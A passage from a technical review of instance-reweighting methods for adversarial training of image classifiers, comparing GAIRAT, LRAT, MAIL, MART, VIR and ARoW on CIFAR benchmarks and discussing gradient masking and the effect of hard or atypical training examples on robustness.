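The baselines vary because the groups trained their networks differently, but in every row GAIRAT led AT by five to eleven points under PGD and trailed it by 7.6 to 16 points under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was one to two points lower than AT's. GAIRAT therefore appeared to narrow the gap between clean and robust accuracy under PGD but widened it under AutoAttack. In the first row, clean accuracy was 87.80% for AT and 86.30% for GAIRAT, and the gap under AutoAttack was 39 points for AT and 46 for GAIRAT.

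Gao and colleagues also tested a WideResNet-32-10, where GAIRAT came within two points of AT under AutoAttack. But they report 44.63% for GAIRAT under both CW and AutoAttack, with the same margin of error, so one of the two results may be a misprint.

The failure also occurs on datasets other than CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, Yang and colleagues found that GAIRAT scored 11 points higher than AT under PGD-20 but nine points lower under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, GAIRAT scored lower than AT under both attacks, with 24.19% against AT's 28.66% under AutoAttack. *Robust Alignment* (Wang et al., 2026) reports 58.43% clean and 17.54% robust accuracy for GAIRAT on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, compared with 60.74% and 22.44% for the margin-based method.

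Adding the weights to TRADES gave similar results. With a WideResNet-32-10, Gao and colleagues found that the weights raised accuracy under PGD from 55.11% to 63.34% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.14% to 37.82%.

### How uneven weights can mask the gradient

Yang and colleagues ran each attack in AutoAttack separately on GAIRAT and on their own method, ARoW, which increases the TRADES penalty on less robust images. The separate results show more clearly what went wrong.

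| Attack | GAIRAT | ARoW |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 67.27% | 58.38% |
| Self-adjusting PGD, cross-entropy | 63.14% | 56.07% |
| Self-adjusting PGD, scale-free loss | 46.48% | 55.17% |
| FAB | 49.35% | 56.69% |
| Square Attack | 55.19% | 63.50% |

Square Attack uses no gradients, so it has less information than PGD and should find fewer mistakes, as it does on ARoW. But on GAIRAT, accuracy is 12 points lower under Square Attack than under PGD-20. Square Attack can only beat PGD by that much if the model's gradients are a poor guide to its mistakes, which is why researchers treat this pattern as a sign of gradient masking.

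Although Yang and colleagues describe gradient masking as a gradient close to zero, the most effective of the five attacks in the table, the self-adjusting attack with the scale-free loss, also uses gradients. GAIRAT's scores therefore do contain useful directions that cross-entropy fails to pick out.

One possible explanation is that the weights make the network less confident. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so under equal weights, training keeps slightly raising the correct score of every safe picture. GAIRAT removes that pressure as soon as PGD stops succeeding, so a picture can stay just beyond PGD's reach with a low, flat set of scores. Gao and colleagues found that about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training pictures had weights below 0.2, so in a batch of 128 only about 26 pictures would still have much influence.

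The TRADES version fits this account. In the original paper, it weights the clean loss and leaves the consistency penalty at full strength. The loss on a safe picture is therefore almost entirely the penalty, which a network can reduce by making its predictions flatter everywhere.

The rule also uses PGD with cross-entropy to decide which pictures need more training, so a change that merely hinders PGD lowers a picture's weight just as real robustness would. Wang and colleagues found a picture that PGD failed to break in 50 steps, which put it among the safest. PGD's progress had stalled at about the 14th step, and a version with momentum and an adjustable step size broke the picture at the 15th. With K = 50 and λ = 0, the GAIRAT formula gives this picture a weight of 0.00005 based on the original attack and 0.98 based on the modified one.

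Wang and colleagues blame GAIRAT's weakness on such errors. The step count depends on the attack's path and has only eleven possible values when K is 10. The researchers found that some pictures with κ = 10 were critical for robustness. There were few of these pictures, but GAIRAT gives them almost no weight in training.

Favouring vulnerable pictures doesn't have to mask the gradient, however. ARoW also favours them, and its accuracy hardly varies between gradient-based attacks. It multiplies the TRADES penalty by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class under attack, and leaves the clean loss unweighted. A safe picture with p = 0.82 therefore still gets about a fifth of the penalty weight of a vulnerable one with p = 0.14, and its full share of the clean loss. This suggests that GAIRAT's gradient masking is more likely to come from the steepness of its weights than from their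 direction.

### Can training against one attack defend against others?

GAIRAT's developers acknowledged the problem in the published paper's conclusion. They replied that a defence trained against one attack can't be expected to stop all others, and that training should ideally include examples from all known attacks.

Training on PGD alone doesn't explain why GAIRAT loses so much more accuracy under AutoAttack than standard AT, which also trains on PGD alone. In the WideResNet test by Wang and colleagues, standard AT's accuracy was only one point lower against AutoAttack than against PGD, while GAIRAT's was 18 points lower. The choice of training attack doesn't seem to be the main problem either. When Gao and colleagues trained with CW attacks and kept GAIRAT's weighting rule, the network still did poorly against CW.

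The paper's own experiment with a second attack had a better outcome. It started from robust self-training, a form of TRADES that uses 500,000 extra images with machine-generated labels. The new version split each image's penalty between two attacks, giving weight ω to PGD and 1 − ω to CW. With a WideResNet-28-10, it reached 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 89.36% clean accuracy, compared with 59.53% and 89.69% for robust self-training without the weights.

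Those results are respectable, but they give little support to weighting by step count. The two weights always add to 1, so no picture loses influence overall. For a safe picture, training shifts from PGD towards CW. Once the method stopped ignoring safe pictures, it lost the AutoAttack problem but also nearly all of its advantage over unweighted training.

### Local reweighting

Gao and colleagues also based their method on shifting weight within each picture. They had found that the 10,000 training pictures most vulnerable to PGD were not the same as the 10,000 most vulnerable to CW, so a picture that is safe against one attack may still help a model learn to resist another.

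Their method, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), creates a PGD version and a CW version of every picture. The loss for picture i is

$$\Big[C-\sum_j \omega_{ij}\Big]_+ L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\sum_j \omega_{ij}\,L(\theta,\tilde x_{ij},y_i)$$

Here j runs over the attacks, and the brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero. If the weights on the attacked versions add up to less than C, the clean picture makes up the difference, so no picture drops out completely. (In practice, the main experiments shared this extra weight between the clean picture and its PGD version.)

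The weights also vary much less than GAIRAT's. Each is 2√(1 − V), where V measures how well the picture withstands the attack. For PGD, V is the probability of the correct class. For CW, it is that probability minus the highest probability among the wrong classes. Under PGD, a safe picture with a probability of 0.82 gets a weight of 0.85, and a hard one with 0.14 gets 1.85. The hard picture counts about twice as much, whereas with GAIRAT the ratio could be 22,000.

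| Network | Method | Clean | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AT | 82.88% | 51.16% | 49.74% | 48.57% |
| ResNet-18 | GAIRAT | 80.97% | 56.29% | 45.77% | 32.57% |
| ResNet-18 | LRAT | 82.80% | 53.01% | 50.49% | 48.60% |
| WideResNet-32-10 | AT | 83.42% | 53.13% | 52.26% | 46.21% |
| WideResNet-32-10 | LRAT | 83.02% | 55.01% | 53.72% | 46.13% |

LRAT repaired the damage but barely improved on AT. Its AutoAttack scores are within a tenth of a point of AT's, well inside the variation between test runs, and its clean accuracy is slightly lower. It gains one or two points under PGD and CW, but it trained on both attacks, while AT trained only on PGD. LRAT also computes two attacks for each image, which roughly doubles the most compute-intensive part of training. Gao and colleagues admit that the improvement under AutoAttack is minor. The TRADES version did no better,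 with 48.24% against 48.15% on a ResNet-18.

Their tests of the separate parts are more informative. A ResNet-18 with the gentle weights, PGD as the only attack and no minimum C reached 47.72% under AutoAttack. That is below AT but 15 points above GAIRAT, even though this version also gives safe pictures smaller weights across the batch. The gentler slope may not explain the whole gain over GAIRAT, because this version also measures vulnerability by probability instead of step count. Adding the CW attack raised the result only to 47.80%, and adding the minimum raised it to 48.60%.

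Gao and colleagues set the minimum, C, to 0.1. The PGD weight alone exceeds that unless the network gives the correct class a probability above 99.75% under attack. Few images should meet that condition in an adversarially trained network, so it is hard to see how the minimum could make a difference of 0.8 points.

In *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023) also set a minimum weight, by adding a constant to every weight. They likewise found that GAIRAT did well against PGD and poorly against CW and AutoAttack, and they report that their rule consistently beat GAIRAT across a range of attacks. Their rule also measures vulnerability by the network's predictions instead of by step count, so the minimum weight may explain only part of the improvement.

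Keeping GAIRAT's weights but changing the labels has helped only a little. *Dynamic Label Adversarial Training for Deep Learning Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) combined GAIRAT with labels from a second network that guides the first. Accuracy in the paper's hardest test rose from 40.30% to 42.60% on a WideResNet-34-10 and from 35.70% to 37.90% on a ResNet-18.

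## Weighting by prediction margin and by misclassification

GAIRAT measures an image's difficulty by how many steps an attack needs to make the network misclassify it. Several other rules also give hard images more weight, but they measure difficulty by the probabilities the network gives to each class. None of them loses as much accuracy under AutoAttack as GAIRAT does. The clearest gains come from rules that apply the weight to the TRADES penalty and leave the loss on the correct label unweighted.

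### The probabilistic margin

Wang and colleagues measure difficulty by the probabilistic margin, the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability among the wrong classes:

$$\mathrm{PM}(x,y)=p_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}p_j(x)$$

The margin runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when the network is right, negative when it is wrong, and zero when the correct class and the most probable wrong class are tied. Two pictures can have the same cross-entropy loss but different margins. If the correct class has a probability of 0.4 in both, the loss is 0.92 for each. But if the most probable wrong class has a probability of 0.1 in the first and 0.55 in the second, the margins are 0.3 and −0.15, and the network misclassifies only the second.

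The clean margin uses the original image and the adversarial margin uses the attacked one. With either margin, a ResNet-18 trained with weighted AT reached about 44% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 36% for step-count weights. With weighted TRADES, the adversarial margin gave higher AutoAttack accuracy than the clean margin (50.60% versus 49.52%) but about two points lower clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues used the adversarial margin in their main experiments.

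One argument for using margins instead of step counts is that a step count has few possible values and depends on the attack's path. Images with step counts of 7 and 9 had nearly the same typical margin, while images with the same count often had very different margins.

Margins are continuous, and the adversarial margin depends only on where the attack ends. It still overstates an image's robustness if PGD stalls. The clean margin avoids this error because it requires no attack.

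### From margin to weight

Wang and colleagues call their method margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL). Each picture's raw weight is

$$\omega=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(-\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta)\big)$$

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The raw weight is one half when the margin equals β, and γ sets how steeply the weight falls as the margin grows. The program rescales the weights to average 1, and all weights stay at 1 for the first 74 epochs, the burn-in period.

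The published settings are γ = 10 and β = −0.5 for standard AT, and γ = 2 and β = 0 for TRADES. The table shows both settings applied to a batch of three images.

| Adversarial margin | Raw weight, AT setting | Share of batch | Raw weight, TRADES setting | Share of batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.000002 | 0.0003% | 0.17 | 11.7% |
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.9% | 0.50 | 34.8% |
| −0.6 | 0.73 | 99.1% | 0.77 | 53.5% |

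With the AT setting, the hardest picture gets about 320,000 times as much weight as the safest, compared with 22,000 times in GAIRAT. A picture on the boundary gets less than 1% of the hardest picture's weight. With the TRADES setting, the hardest picture gets less than five times as much weight as the safest.

As with GAIRAT, mislabelled images tend to get large weights, and Wang and colleagues warn that this could make the network fit wrong labels.

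### What MAIL gains and loses

The main results for CIFAR-10 come from a WideResNet-32-10, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 87.80% | 49.43% | 48.46% |
| MAIL-AT | 84.83% | 58.86% | 47.10% |
| TRADES | 86.36% | 54.88% | 53.40% |
| MAIL-TRADES | 84.00% | 57.40% | 53.90% |

MAIL-AT gained more than nine points of accuracy under PGD but lost 1.4 under AutoAttack and three on clean images. The gap between clean and AutoAttack accuracy shrank from 39.3 to 37.7 points only because clean accuracy fell further. MAIL-TRADES gained half a point under AutoAttack, which is close to the variation between runs, and lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy.

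On a ResNet-18, MAIL-TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.10% to 50.60% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.00% to 81.84%. It lost almost one clean point for each robust point gained, a ratio similar to the one Zhang and colleagues got when they raised the TRADES penalty from 1 to 5. The clean accuracy loss may be larger, because another table in the MAIL paper lists the same robust accuracy for this method but only 80.49% clean accuracy.

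### Does the milder spread protect the TRADES version?

MAIL-TRADES has milder weights than MAIL-AT, but it also uses them differently. In MAIL-AT, the weight multiplies the loss on the attacked picture's label, which is the whole loss. In MAIL-TRADES, it multiplies only the consistency penalty:

$$\sum_i\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\frac{\omega_i}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}_i\Big]$$

KLᵢ is the divergence between the network's predictions on picture i and on its attacked version.

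In MAIL-AT, a weight near zero effectively removes a picture from training. In MAIL-TRADES, the network still learns the picture's label from the clean loss but is barely penalized for changing its answer under attack. The weight therefore sets the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy separately for each picture. With 1/λ = 5, the three pictures in the table above have penalty factors of about 1.8, 5.2 and 8.0.

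Some evidence suggests that the spread of the weights matters. Wang and colleagues replaced the sigmoid in MAIL-TRADES with a rule that used only two raw weights, 0.2 for safe images and 0.8 for hard ones. This rule reached 50.30% accuracy under AutoAttack, so a fourfold difference in weight was enough to nearly match the sigmoid's 50.60%. Computing margins from raw scores instead of probabilities lowered accuracy to 49.20%. Raw scores have no upper limit, so their margins can produce much more uneven weights.

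Where the weight is applied also seems to matter. When Wang and colleagues changed the attack used in training, MAIL-AT's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 44.22% to 37.20% with CW attacks and to 32.10% with attacks that maximise the KL divergence. MAIL-TRADES reached about 50% with either PGD or KL attacks. Running MAIL-AT with the milder setting would distinguish between the two explanations. The closest evidence comes from combining MAIL with another method, MART.

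### MART and misclassified pictures

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, asked whether pictures that the network gets wrong without any attack should have special treatment. They trained an eight-layer network with standard AT and collected the 13% of training pictures that it misclassified. For comparison, they took an equally large set that it classified correctly. They then retrained the network several times, changing the treatment of one set at a time, and measured robust accuracy with PGD-20:

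- Leaving the misclassified pictures unattacked during training sharply lowered robust accuracy, while doing the same to the correctly classified ones lowered it only slightly.
- Using a weak one-step attack on the misclassified pictures made almost no difference, but using it on the correctly classified ones did some harm.
- Adding a consistency penalty helped in both cases, but helped more on the misclassified pictures.

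Their method, misclassification aware adversarial training (MART), therefore concentrates the penalty on pictures that the network gets wrong. Its loss is

$$\sum_i\Big[\mathrm{BCE}(\tilde x_i,y_i)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}_i\,\big(1-p_{y_i}(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

The penalty is multiplied by 1 − p, the network's error on the clean picture, where p is the probability it gives the correct class. The penalty therefore shrinks to a tenth when p is 0.9, but only to seven tenths when p is 0.3. The weighting is gradual because training can't directly optimise a hard rule that switches the penalty on only for misclassified pictures.

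BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, is the usual cross-entropy on the attacked picture plus −log(1 − q), where q is the highest probability among the wrong classes. The extra term lowers q. Unlike TRADES, MART has no classification loss on clean pictures, and it applies the full classification loss to every attacked picture.

In the original tests with a WideResNet-34-10, MART reached 58.56% accuracy under PGD-20, against 56.40% for TRADES and 52.68% for AT. Its clean accuracy was 84.17%, almost the same as TRADES but three points below AT. Wang, Zou and colleagues also tried a gradient-free attack and found no sign of gradient masking. Later tests with AutoAttack were less favourable to MART. The table gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10.

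| Tested by | Network | AT | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2021) | WideResNet-32-10 | 87.80 / 48.46 | 86.36 / 53.40 | 84.76 / 51.40 |
| Yang and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.02 / 53.98 | 85.86 / 54.31 | 83.17 / 51.84 |
| Fakorede and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.17 / 51.90 | 85.20 / 53.09 | 84.59 / 51.21 |

MART scored lower than TRADES on both measures in all three tests, and it beat AT under AutoAttack in only one. Yang and colleagues suspect gradient masking, because MART had 56.30% accuracy under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack but 51.87% under its scale-free one. But the evidence is weaker than for GAIRAT, because Square Attack caused fewer errors than the cross-entropy attack, as expected for a network without masking.

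MART does better on datasets with more classes, where networks misclassify more training images. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Fakorede and colleagues measured 19.23% accuracy under AutoAttack for MART and 16.81% for TRADES, though MART's clean accuracy was three points lower. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that MART improved robust accuracy over TRADES by only 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by more than six.

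Wang and colleagues (2021) also added MAIL weights to MART. They used the mild setting from TRADES but applied the weights to the boosted cross-entropy. On a ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.28% to 84.12%, but AutoAttack accuracy fell from 48.40% to 47.20%. Even mild weights lowered robustness when they multiplied the classification loss, which suggests that the smaller spread of the weights explains only part of MAIL-TRADES's advantage.

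### Vulnerability-aware reweighting

Fakorede and colleagues argue that the adversarial margin ignores how difficult a picture was before the attack. Their rule, vulnerability-aware instance reweighting (VIR), combines the network's confidence on the clean picture with the change that the attack causes:

$$\omega_i=\alpha\,e^{-\gamma p_{y_i}(x_i)}\cdot\mathrm{KL}_i+\beta$$

The exponential is large when the correct class has a low probability on the clean image. KLᵢ is treated as a fixed number here, so training doesn't minimize the weight itself. The constant β keeps every weight above a minimum.

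In VIR-AT, the weight multiplies the classification loss, with α = 7, γ = 10 and β = 0.007. In VIR-TRADES, it multiplies the penalty, with α = 8, γ = 3 and β = 1.6. The CIFAR-10 results are averages over four runs.

| Network | Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AT | 84.12% | 47.92% |
| ResNet-18 | VIR-AT | 84.59% | 48.21% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 83.56% | 48.32% |
| ResNet-18 | VIR-TRADES | 82.03% | 51.03% |
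| WideResNet-34-10 | AT | 86.17% | 51.90% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | VIR-AT | 87.13% | 51.94% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 85.20% | 53.09% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | VIR-TRADES | 84.95% | 54.55% |

VIR-AT avoids the losses of GAIRAT and MAIL-AT but barely improves robustness. On the wide network, it gains more than five points under PGD-100, but this gain disappears under AutoAttack, and the remaining benefit is about one point of clean accuracy. VIR-TRADES gains 1.5 to 2.7 points under AutoAttack but loses some clean accuracy. Both patterns held when Fakorede and colleagues added 20 million generated training images. VIR-AT then gained 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 0.5 points of robust accuracy, while VIR-TRADES lost 0.6 points of clean accuracy and gained 1.3 points of robust accuracy.

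On a ResNet-18, weighting AT by clean confidence alone raises accuracy under PGD but lowers it under AutoAttack, from 47.92% to 45.48%. Weighting by the KL divergence alone changes little. Using both without a minimum weight gives 47.32% under AutoAttack, about 0.9 points below the full VIR rule but more than 14 points above GAIRAT in the same study. The minimum weight therefore can't explain most of VIR's advantage over GAIRAT.

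An AI-designed rule also sets a minimum. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI systems on machine learning research, GPT-5.4 devised an adversarial training method with weights of

$$0.35+0.65\,\max\big(1-p_y,\ \mathrm{sigmoid}(-m)\big)$$

where m is the margin between the raw scores. The largest possible weight is less than three times the smallest, a much gentler spread than in MAIL-AT.

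The VIR algorithm, as printed, doesn't rescale its weights to average 1, which makes VIR-AT's results harder to interpret. When the burn-in period ends, a safe picture's weight falls from 1 to about 0.007, and many harder pictures also get weights far below 1. This would sharply shrink the training steps at about the same time as the learning rate is cut tenfold. Some of the benefit may therefore come from slower training, which can limit robust overfitting.

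### Weighting the penalty by failure under attack

ARoW (anti-robust weighted regularization), the method that Yang and colleagues compared with GAIRAT, resembles MART but weights the penalty by the network's error on the attacked picture. Its full loss is

$$\sum_i\Big[L_{\mathrm{LS}}(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\frac{2}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}_i\,\big(1-p_{y_i}(\tilde x_i)\big)\Big]$$

L with the subscript LS is cross-entropy with label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty about each label.

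The weight comes from a bound on the robust error. Yang and colleagues proved that this error is at most the clean error plus the probability that the attack both changes the network's answer and leaves the correct class with a probability p below one half. They replaced the second condition, which counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if not, with 2(1 − p), which is never smaller. They also replaced the change of answer with the KL divergence, which can be smaller than the 0-or-1 value it replaces. As they acknowledge, the final loss is therefore no longer an upper bound on the robust error.

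On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, ARoW reached 87.65% clean and 55.15% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 85.86% and 54.31% for TRADES. It is the only rule in this section that clearly improved on TRADES in both measures. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was about the same, and AutoAttack accuracy rose from 29.07% to 30.42%.

Yang and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty on a ResNet-18, which shows whether ARoW raises clean or robust accuracy only by lowering the other.

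| Method | 1/λ | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 6 | 82.41% | 49.63% |
| ARoW | 2.5 | 85.30% | 49.66% |
| ARoW | 4 | 83.73% | 50.55% |
| ARoW | 5 | 82.53% | 51.33% |

ARoW had almost three points more clean accuracy at equal robustness, and 1.7 points more robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy. This is a better trade-off than changing the TRADES penalty would normally give.

The weights don't account for all of ARoW's lead over TRADES. Label smoothing also helps TRADES, and when both methods used it on the wide network, ARoW's lead shrank to 1.3 points in clean accuracy and 0.5 points in robust accuracy. The robust gain also depended on averaging the network's parameters over the later part of training. Without this averaging, ARoW scored 52.95% under AutoAttack and TRADES scored 53.16%, although ARoW still led by two points in clean accuracy.

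The gains in robust accuracy came mostly on the less robust images, which the rule was meant to help. Yang and colleagues divided the test images into four groups according to how well a standard AT network withstood an attack on them. Under PGD-10, ARoW classified 166 more images correctly than TRADES, and only five of these came from the most robust group. Reducing the penalty on safe images therefore didn't make similar test images less robust.

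### How much penalty each picture receives

The rules are easier to compare by the total factor on the penalty than by the weight alone. The table uses the published settings for wide networks and three invented pictures from a two-class problem. The network gives the correct class of the safe picture a probability of 0.95 before an attack and 0.82 after it. These probabilities are 0.90 and 0.20 for the vulnerable picture, and 0.30 and 0.10 for the misclassified one. The MAIL row assumes the batch contains only these three pictures.

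| Method | Safe | Correct but vulnerable | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 1.8 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| MART | 0.25 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| VIR-TRADES | 8.2 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| ARoW | 1.1 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

ARoW multiplies the penalty by at most 6, the factor TRADES uses for every picture, so its advantage comes from relaxing the penalty where the network is already robust. In VIR-TRADES, by contrast, the minimum weight of 1.6 raises the factor to at least 8 for every picture, and the factor varies little between pictures. Some of its gain in robust accuracy may therefore come from the stronger penalty alone, and TRADES with a factor of 8 or more would be a fairer baseline.

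MART gives little penalty to images that are classified correctly but are vulnerable to attack, although these images cause the boundary error that TRADES is meant to reduce. Its classification loss partly compensates for this because it still trains on the attacked versions of these images.

Yang and colleagues reversed MART's weight, multiplying the penalty by the clean picture's p instead of 1 − p. This would give the three pictures factors of 7.6, 7.2 and 2.4. The reversed version had 88.53% clean accuracy and 54.79% accuracy under the most damaging of AutoAttack's four attacks, compared with 83.17% and 51.28% for MART. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the new version also replaced MART's classification loss with a loss on clean pictures.

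Its results are also close to ARoW's 87.65% and 55.17%, even though the two rules treat safe and misclassified pictures differently. Both apply a strong penalty to pictures that are correctly classified but vulnerable. This suggests that these pictures matter most for the penalty, and that misclassified pictures may need less emphasis than they get in MART.

A more recent experiment also supports emphasizing vulnerable training images. In *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, Li and Spratling (2025) define an image's vulnerability as the rise in loss that an attack causes. They found that vulnerability becomes more uneven across images during adversarial training. When their CIFAR-10 network was most robust, attacks within the usual radius could change its prediction on about 20% of the training images, while about half of the training images withstood a perturbation twice as large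 in the same direction.

They then trained the network for ten more epochs, penalizing changes in the raw scores only for the most vulnerable tenth of each batch. As they strengthened this penalty, robust accuracy on test pictures rose and clean accuracy fell. Every picture kept its full classification loss, so the gain didn't require giving up training on the safe ones.

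## What hard and atypical examples do to a robust model

The rules in the last two sections give hard pictures more weight, on the assumption that a network becomes more robust by fitting them. Three research groups tested this assumption, mostly by changing which pictures the network trains on. They found that fitting the hardest or least typical pictures tends to lower robust accuracy on new pictures, although it can raise clean accuracy.

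### The memorisation value

A network can classify a training picture correctly because it has learned a pattern that other pictures share, or because it has stored that one picture's label. Xu and colleagues tell these cases apart with the memorisation value, a measure from earlier work on ordinary training:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x_i)=\Pr_{F\leftarrow A(D)}\big[F(x_i)=y_i\big]-\Pr_{F\leftarrow A(D\setminus x_i)}\big[F(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

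Here A is the training procedure, D the training set and F the resulting network. The formula compares networks trained on all of D with networks trained without picture i. If 95% of networks classify a picture correctly when trained with it but only 30% do when trained without it, its memorisation value is 0.65, and most networks can't work out its label from the other pictures.

Xu and colleagues call a training picture atypical if its value is above 0.15 and typical if it is below 0.02. They sort test pictures by influence, which is how much the chance of classifying a test picture correctly falls when one training picture is removed. A test picture is atypical if some atypical training picture has an influence above 0.15 on it. The two pictures usually look alike. The typical test set leaves out pictures with an influence above 0.02 and pictures that ordinary networks get right less than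 80% of the time, so the set is easy by design.

### What fitting atypical pictures changes

Xu and colleagues first looked at networks trained with standard adversarial training on all of CIFAR-100. These networks fitted nearly all the atypical training images. On atypical test images, clean accuracy rose to about 40% during training, but robust accuracy stayed near 10% throughout. Memorising atypical images helped the networks recognise similar images only when those images had no adversarial changes.

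The shortage of data that Schmidt and colleagues described would explain this, since the training set may contain only one or two images similar to an atypical test image.

The second experiment used all the typical training pictures plus none, a fifth or all of the atypical ones. At the end of training, a ResNet-18 given no atypical pictures had 92% clean and 52% robust accuracy on typical test pictures. With all the atypical pictures included, the figures were 85% and 44%. Adding atypical pictures did no such harm in ordinary training, where clean accuracy on typical CIFAR-100 pictures rose slightly. Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet were similar, but the harm was clearest on datasets with many atypical pictures.

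Xu and colleagues suspect that the damage comes from atypical pictures that resemble another class. One plate in CIFAR-100 looks much like an apple, and a network that learns to call such pictures plates will be worse at recognizing apples. The direct evidence is weak. They report that the average cosine distance between the network's internal representations of different classes fell from 0.66 to 0.59 as they added atypical pictures, which would mean that the classes became harder to tell apart. But the formula they print is for cosine similarity, and a drop in similarity would mean that the classes became easier to tell apart.

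The figures for typical pictures also come from the end of training, after robust overfitting has lowered robust accuracy. Xu and colleagues ran standard AT on the full CIFAR-100 training set again and saved a ResNet-18 at two points during training. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under PGD.

| Network saved at | All test pictures | Typical | Atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
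| Best robust accuracy | 56.9 / 27.4 | 90.6 / 59.0 | 29.5 / 7.7 |
| Best clean accuracy | 57.8 / 21.9 | 88.3 / 51.0 | 40.1 / 8.3 |

The network with the best clean accuracy came late in training. It was more than ten points more accurate on clean atypical pictures, but its robust accuracy on typical ones was eight points lower. Over the whole test set, its clean accuracy was 0.9 points higher and its robust accuracy was 5.5 points lower (3.4 points lower under AutoAttack).

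Stopping early also gave better robustness on typical pictures (59.0%) than training to the end without the atypical pictures (52%). The comparison is rough because the two runs used different schedules, but it suggests that early stopping avoids much of the harm without discarding any pictures. Early stopping does lower clean accuracy on atypical pictures.

### Training on only the easiest or hardest pictures

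Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, rank pictures by their loss instead. They average each picture's adversarial loss over all epochs, and its difficulty is roughly the share of the training set with a lower average:

$$d(x)=\Pr\big[\bar L(x)>\bar L(\tilde x)\big]+\tfrac12\Pr\big[\bar L(x)=\bar L(\tilde x)\big]$$

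Here x̃ is a picture drawn at random from the training set. If the four pictures from the earlier batch example, with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.0, made up the whole set, their difficulties would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Liu and colleagues used the opposite scale in the 2021 version of the paper, and the sample pictures in the published version still show the old values. Measuring difficulty takes only one training run, whereas measuring the memorisation value requires training many networks with and without each picture.

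They then trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 from each class, using either the easiest images, a random selection or the hardest. With PGD adversarial training at ε = 8/255, the network showed no robust overfitting when trained on the easiest images and clear overfitting on the random ones. When trained on the hardest, it barely beat guessing on the test set, even with much longer training or a different optimiser. Ordinary training on the hardest images worked far better.

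In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with a WideResNet-28-10 and several values of ε. They scored difficulty by how often the network misclassified an image during training and measured robust accuracy with adaptive auto attack (A³), which is designed for reliable evaluation.

| ε in training | Easiest 10,000: clean | Robust | Hardest 10,000: clean | Robust |
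|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 78.46% | – | 77.60% | – |
| 2/255 | 75.66% | 62.00% | 45.47% | 22.54% |
| 4/255 | 69.65% | 51.51% | 32.17% | 9.04% |
| 8/255 | 61.63% | 39.56% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

In ordinary training, the hardest images were almost as useful as the easiest. But at a perturbation size of 8/255, training on the hardest ones gave robust accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing.

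Real training mixes easy and hard pictures, so Liu and colleagues also divided the training set into ten groups by difficulty and tracked each group's loss. The loss on the easiest group fell first. Late in training, the loss on the harder groups fell fastest, and robust error on test pictures rose over the same period. This fits the idea that hard pictures cause robust overfitting, but the learning rate is also low at that stage, so the timing alone doesn't establish the cause.

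Another of their experiments suggests that hard pictures have some value. They started with the easiest 10,000 pictures and added harder ones until they had all 50,000. The network still benefited from the extra pictures, as long as training stopped early.

### Do networks learn hard pictures too little or too much?

Methods that favour hard pictures assume that the network hasn't learned them well enough. Wang and Liu (2025) dispute this in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*. They measured how far an attack moved a ResNet-18's raw class scores on CIFAR-10 test pictures. After ordinary training, the scores moved further on pictures that the network got wrong under a random perturbation than on those it got right. After standard AT, with PGD as the attack, they moved less on the pictures it got wrong. Wang and Liu conclude that adversarial training already makes the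 network's response to hard pictures too stable, and that making it more stable damages the decision boundary.

The measurement has a simpler explanation. The closer a picture is to the boundary, the smaller the change in scores needed to move it to the wrong side, so misclassified pictures could show smaller changes even if the network has not learned them better. The result still shows that the size of the change is a poor measure of how much more training a picture needs.

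### A linear model of the harm

Liu and colleagues proved that hard training examples are worse for a linear classifier. Their data come in several groups. In group k, the two classes scatter around the points r_kη and −r_kη, where η is a fixed direction of length 1 and the noise has size 1 in every direction. A small r_k puts the classes close together, which makes the group hard. The classifier trains on n points from a single group, l, and is tested on attacked points from all the groups. Its expected error is

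$$R(r_l,\epsilon)=\sum_k p_k\,\Pr\big[Z>r_k\,g(r_l)-\epsilon\big]$$

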